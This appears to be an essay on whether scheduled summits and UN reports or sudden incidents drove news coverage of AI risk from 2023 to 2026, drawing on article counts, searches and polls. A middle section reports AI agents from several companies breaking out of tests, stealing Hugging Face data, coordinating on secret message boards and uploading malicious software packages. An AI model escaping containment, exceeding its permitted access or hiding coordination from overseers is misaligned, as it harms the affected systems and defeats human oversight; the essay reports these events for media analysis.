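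Barbados wanted the Bridgetown summit to focus on countries that cannot test AI systems themselves. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have about 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers planned no negotiated text and left military AI off the agenda. They expected about 150 participants, but the Berliner Zeitung put the number at more than 250.

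Guterres ended the day by asking governments to write, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The hosts also issued a "call to action" urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

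None of this is binding. The Berliner Zeitung noted that Guterres wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund, but that the declaration named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Bridgetown also had rivals. Norway and Finland had already collected signatures from 32 countries for a call to control the most advanced models, and 18 leaders backed a separate appeal by President Emmanuel Macron of France.

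General news organisations gave the summit more visible coverage than the panel's own publications had received. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) appeared in at least nine languages. Mediafax carried AFP's reporting in Romanian in *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) used a story from Belgium's national news agency, and WAM, the Emirati state news agency, published *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

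Some coverage that looks independent came from the UN itself. Global Issues and allAfrica republished UN News articles. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which ran on a German financial site, follows the UN News text almost sentence by sentence. Any measure of the summit's effect should therefore sort articles by who wrote them.

All eight of these reports on the summit's outcome have Guterres or "the UN chief" in the headline, and none of the headlines mentions the summit, Barbados or the panel. Eight articles are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a famous person's blunt demand attracted the coverage. They also suggest that the summit drew attention to the risk rather than to itself, which is what a campaigner would want. Two of the articles, in Mediafax and The Brussels Times, mentioned "killer robots", although the organisers had kept military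 AI off the agenda.

The Bridgetown summit doesn't fit neatly into either the calendar view or the shock view. It had a date, guests and a programme, and reporters could prepare for it. But it would probably not have happened without the summer's incidents, and the UN did not wait for the meeting it had already scheduled for May. If officials add a summit whenever concern rises, summit dates partly depend on the shocks, and researchers who count every summit as a scheduled event will attribute to the calendar some attention that the shocks created.

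The date was not especially good for publicity either. The summit opened the day after COP31 finally closed in Antalya, when editors interested in UN diplomacy had a failed climate deal to cover.

### The timetable for 2027

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Doomsday Clock announcement, which now covers AI |
| Not announced | Third full International AI Safety Report |
| May | Second Global Dialogue, in New York, with the panel's first comprehensive report |
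| From 21 June | AI summit in Geneva, back-to-back with AI for Good |
| From September | General Assembly session that will review the panel and the Dialogue |
| 8–19 November | COP32 in Addis Ababa |
| Late November | End of the year Guterres gave governments to agree a framework |

The meetings in May and June could add to each other's coverage, as Tuchman's "continuing news" suggests, because a reporter who has read the panel's report in May will have questions for ministers in Geneva. The meetings are in different cities, so each may also attract local correspondents who would not travel to the other.

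The reports and meetings are at least as likely to crowd each other out. The organisations overlap so much that an editor may see the meetings as one story. Bengio leads both scientific reports, and both describe the same "evidence dilemma". If the third International AI Safety Report comes out shortly before the Geneva summit, as earlier editions did before their summits, editors would receive two long expert reports on AI within about six weeks. The IPCC's 2014 emissions report, its second report in a fortnight, received weak coverage, and the same may happen here.

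Researchers can tell the two outcomes apart by counting the articles on the Geneva summit that cite the UN panel's findings. They should also measure both meetings against one baseline, taken from the weeks before late April. A separate baseline for Geneva would include the weeks around the New York meeting, so any rise in attention in May would make the June rise look smaller.

### Will there be a yearly rhythm?

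People who expect the UN's AI calendar to draw regular public attention can point to the resolution, which requires a report and a meeting every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. The UN hoped the meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, would become the main place where the world discusses AI (UN News, 2025). NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed planning the meetings as a sequence. The next Dialogue should also produce more news than the first. The resolution asks the Dialogue's two co-chairs to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which gives governments something to disagree about. UN correspondents can also cover the meeting from their own offices in New York.

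The Dialogue's membership could matter even more. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Climate coverage tends to rise when a country's own government has a decision to make, so the Dialogue may lead newspapers that ignored the Bletchley Park and Paris summits to cover AI risk.

The panel may draw less attention in future. Its next report can't be billed as the first global assessment of AI, and it still won't be allowed to make recommendations. Guterres, the panel's best-known spokesman, leaves office in December 2026. He told reporters that he would urge his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, but a less familiar Secretary-General may make fewer headlines. The two-day Dialogue also gives a story much less time to develop than a two-week COP does. If concern about AI fades, governments could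 shrink the arrangement or let it lapse when they review it.

Officials could turn their attention to AI every year without the press doing the same, as seems to have happened with nuclear treaty conferences. UN News, IISD and universities will almost certainly cover the May meeting, so their articles are weak evidence of public attention. Better evidence would be a rise in reporting by general news organisations in several non-host countries, excluding republished UN text. The case for a yearly cycle of public attention would be much stronger if that rise came in a spring without a serious AI incident and included coverage of the panel's findings as well as the new Secretary-General's speech.

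If a serious incident does happen that spring, heavy coverage in May will prove little, because the incident could explain it. Light coverage would be more informative, because it would mean that editors weren't interested even when a report, a meeting and a recent shock came together. The thematic briefs offer another check, since the panel can publish them in months without a summit. If they get coverage outside UN and specialist outlets, reporters have begun to follow the panel as a source.

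The Assembly's review will show whether governments still want the calendar once the alarm of 2026 has passed. A decision that names the meeting hosting the Dialogue in 2028, and a month close to May, would give newsrooms a date to plan around. If the Dialogue moves back to July, its date will have shifted by two months twice in its first three meetings, and editors will have to look up the date every year.

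## Scheduled and sudden events in AI coverage since 2023

In the first five months of 2023, newspapers wrote a great deal about the dangers of AI, although no government had yet scheduled a summit on the subject and there was no official risk report to cover. Something other than scheduled events must therefore have raised coverage. By 2026 AI had a calendar of summits and official reports, and a run of serious incidents happened in the same year, so 2026 is the first good chance to compare how scheduled and sudden events affect AI coverage.

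### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites for the six months before and after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and Google searches for AI rose at about the same time. The study also used software to sort sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described. The share of articles with at least one sentence about danger, or a related subject such as crime or deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

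Multiplying these figures gives about 50 articles a month that touched on danger before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317. Most of the increase therefore came from growth in AI coverage overall, and only a small part from journalists becoming more inclined to write about danger.

The tone did change, though. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each half of the year. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Mentions of vague threats also roughly doubled.

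Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise. They made no claim about causes, and the second six months they studied also include two well-known public statements. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

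Monthly counts show no obvious peak for the pause letter. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023:

| Month in 2023 | Headlines | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 1.2 |
| February | 133 | 4.8 |
| March | 127 | 4.1 |
| April | 178 | 5.9 |
| May (to the 30th) | 195 | 6.5 |

Coverage more than tripled in February, when Google and Microsoft introduced their chatbots, and fell slightly in March. The letter came out so late in March that much of its effect could be in the April figure. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on the day the extinction statement appeared, so their count cannot show its effect. Their collection is probably also incomplete, since it has only 31 headlines from the *Daily Mail* in five months.

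They classed 37% of the headlines as warnings of "impending danger", but did not give monthly figures. Their examples came from varied occasions. One headline reported Sam Altman's appeal to American senators to regulate AI, at a hearing announced in advance. Another reported Elon Musk's plan to launch a rival chatbot and mentioned his warning of "annihilation".

The letters may have increased talk of AI without making extinction its main subject. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, write that much media attention turned to long-term risks and human extinction after the pause letter. But in 74 opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023, they found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, and some academics had objected to the letter. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and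 her colleagues responded to it with a statement asking people to concentrate on concrete present harms, which gave reporters a conflict to write about but also a subject other than extinction.

### Statements that only their authors can schedule

An open letter is neither a scheduled event nor a sudden one in the ordinary sense. Its organisers choose the day and collect signatures for weeks, but editors cannot plan for it unless someone tells them in advance. Molotch and Lester would have called it routine, because the people who produce it also promote it. It fits Boorstin's definition of a pseudo-event, since its success depends largely on being reported, but it is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it does no harm by itself.

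If researchers count the letters as sudden events, they credit the shock view with attention that no accident caused, but if they count them as scheduled, they credit the calendar view with events that were on nobody's calendar. They would do better to put planned statements in a separate group, along with resignations, essays and unannounced product launches.

The effects of publications like the pause letter are hard to measure because people who want to be heard tend to publish when the subject is already in the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in the same month as the letter, so some of the articles that followed the letter would probably have appeared anyway.

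### Launches, incidents and policy

Existing studies offer the strongest evidence for product launches as a cause of AI coverage, and some evidence for policy events. Xian and colleagues matched jumps in coverage to the chatbot launches of February 2023 and to a White House meeting that May. Bruinsma and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nguyen, mostly of American articles, which found that the amount and focus of coverage followed AI's spread into fields such as finance and health care. About 47% of the articles mainly about AI explicitly mentioned a risk, although such mentions had declined by 2020–2021.

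These studies did not compare launches with incidents, though researchers have data that would allow it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GDELT to find English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They retrieved the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries, about a quarter of those they wanted, partly because many others were behind paywalls. About 38% described at least one harmful effect of AI.

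Existential risk came fifth of six categories of risk, ahead of only environmental risk. The study period includes both letters and the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, yet extinction did not become the usual way to write about AI's dangers. The study compares countries and outlets, not the weeks before and after an event, so extinction could still have dominated particular weeks.

The same researchers found in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) that right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning ones gave most to social, economic and environmental harm. A hack by AI agents and a report on job losses might therefore increase coverage in different newspapers, and a study that followed only a few of them could miss some of the increase.

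### A year with both kinds of event

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could editors plan for it a month ahead? | Who chose the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Second full International AI Safety Report | Roughly | The report's organisers |
| 16 February | New Delhi summit opens | Yes | The Indian government |
| 1 and 6–7 July | UN panel's report and Global Dialogue | Yes | The UN |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | No | Hugging Face |
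| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | No | OpenAI |
| 26 August | Detailed reports on the breach | No | OpenAI and outside investigators |
| 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | No | Coxon |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay | No | Amodei |
| Late September | UN General Assembly's high-level week | Yes | The UN |
| About 25 September | OpenAI pauses more training | No | OpenAI |

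Somebody chose every date in the table, including the dates on which the public learned of accidents. According to Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had stolen some of its data. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to find out whether OpenAI had been affected too, not yet knowing that its own agents had broken out of a test and were responsible.

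Anthropic later admitted to four break-ins by its agents and Meta to one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. In late August investigators reported that some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used secret message boards, and the evaluation organisation METR estimated that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that they had been active on RubyGems, a store of shared software code, but described their actions there as "benign". The researchers who discovered the activity said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages.

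Several of these incidents happened before the one that started the wave. Babel dates the break-in at the wiki to the spring, and attempts on an American university library and Australian health sites to May and June. Journalists and researchers probably found some of them because they had started looking. Boydstun's "patrol mode" describes this behaviour. It complicates the shock view, because some of the later shocks that seem to have drawn attention were partly a result of it. A list of incidents by disclosure date would show a sharp increase after July even if the number of break-ins had stayed the same.

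OpenAI's pauses were also news. The company stopped some training for two weeks in August, and about 25 September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. It is surprising for a technology company to halt work on its best products, and surprise was one of the most common news values in Harcup and O'Neill's sample.

The three views predict different months of highest attention. On the calendar view, attention should be highest in February and early July, with coverage starting to rise before the New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue. On the shock view, attention should be modest in both periods and jump after 16 July and again with each serious disclosure.

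The news-value view is less tied to particular months, but September fits it best. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%, which gave headline writers a figure to use. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a few days later, called for outside evaluators inside companies and coordination on the pace of development. His rival Altman agreed, as did Musk, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times.

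September therefore helps to separate the shock view from the news-value view. AI agents had done their damage before then, and people mostly just said new things about it that month. A defender of the shock view could reply that the incidents had accumulated, and that the resignation would have drawn little notice in a quiet year.

Coverage in July should be counted by week, because the Global Dialogue ended nine days before Hugging Face's disclosure. A monthly total would combine coverage of the main scheduled AI meeting and the year's most important sudden event.

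### What the searches and polls show

The only search data found on fear of AI in 2026 shows a rise in September. Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, which links the rise to Coxon's warning. Searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026%.

A rise of more than 5,000% cannot show how many people were worried, because searches could have gone from 10 to over 510 or from 10,000 to over 510,000. The round number may also be a threshold rather than a measurement, since Google Trends replaces the percentage with the label "Breakout" when a query has grown by more than 5,000%.

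Searches for the phrase in August were less than 2% of September's, although the Hugging Face breach had been public since mid-July and the detailed reports came out on 26 August. The break-ins alone apparently did not make many people ask whether AI would kill them. People may have searched for the companies or the hack instead, so this is evidence only against a narrow version of the shock view, in which harm by itself makes people curious about the larger risk.

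Searches about AI in general, by contrast, were still growing in the year to September 2026, but more slowly than before in many countries, according to Chadha's article *Saudi Arabia leads AI boom cooldown; India sees 83.5% search growth*, on a report by the company Go Vista AI. In India, which hosted the February summit, growth fell from 175.4% to 83.5%. A yearly total cannot show whether searches rose during the summit, but the summit evidently did not keep general curiosity growing as fast as before.

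Even at the slower growth rate of 83.5% a year, searches rise by about 5% a month without any event. A baseline from the seven weeks that end four weeks before a summit would therefore be about 8% too low by the week the summit opened. Unless researchers extended the trend to the date of the event before measuring a rise, every summit would appear to increase attention slightly.

No known article counts allow a comparison of February, July and September 2026. Observers agree that September stood out, but they rely on impressions. Babel judged that Coxon did the most to stir the public. Babaoğlu wrote in *Yapay zeka riskleri 24 saatte gündeme oturdu, uzmanlar mola çağrısı yaptı* that existential risk reached the world's agenda within 24 hours on 9 and 10 September. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support international limits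 on autonomous AI development. Babel mentions the statement but gives far more weight to Coxon's resignation. Galtung and Ruge would have expected this, since reporters can present a resignation as the act of a particular person.

Polls are a poor guide to the wave because many people already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in September 2026 in which most Americans thought that AI could do so. The first question was about whether this was likely and the second about whether it was possible, so the results cannot show whether fear grew. In the earlier poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots also found them at least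 somewhat helpful. People can hold this fear for years without looking anything up, and a sudden event may remind them of it more than persuade them.

AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) cited the 2023 extinction statement as background to the September alarm, more than three years after the statement was published. That is different from continuing weekly coverage, because journalists could cite the statement but still needed a new reason to write an article.

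Critics question whether the events of September were a response to danger. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Much of the month's news did come from people who ran or worked at AI companies. Ryazanov and colleagues found a similar shift after ChatGPT, when a larger share of sentences about AI concerned leaders or reported what somebody had said. The objection is weaker for the break-ins, since Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI had little to gain from admitting responsibility. But it may explain why people in the industry could turn a series of computer break-ins into a debate about extinction.

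### What the General Assembly added

The number of world leaders who raised AI in their speeches during the UN General Assembly's high-level week nearly tripled in a year, to 135. The event did not start this rise in concern, but its date explains why so many leaders spoke about AI within a few days. Few of them would have arranged a speech on the subject in an ordinary week.

The fixed date probably increased official attention in 2026 partly by luck, because Coxon resigned about two weeks before the leaders spoke, which was enough time to change a speech. If he had resigned in October, leaders would still have had the summer's break-ins to discuss, but the largest wave of public alarm would have come too late to affect their speeches.

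The count is a limited measure of attention. A leader who gave AI one sentence counts as much as one who devoted half a speech to it. The UN has 193 member states, so the count cannot rise much further, and in 2027 it will be more useful for detecting a loss of interest than an increase.

Two months later, UN officials used the count from that scheduled week to promote another meeting. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the Bridgetown summit "capitalises on that momentum", according to Global Issues.

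The Security Council also met that September to hear about the existential risks of AI, with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. Apart from country representatives, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, according to an opinion article in IPS Journal. Its writer, a former OECD official, complained that the organisers had invited no women and nobody from civil society, and said they could have asked Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN panel.

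The article also objects to what the Council discussed. Because the Council's mandate is peace and security, the briefing left out jobs, inequality and the effects of AI on young people's mental health, though these harms had been in the news for years. So the meeting gave an even larger audience to the existential risks that had alarmed people in September.
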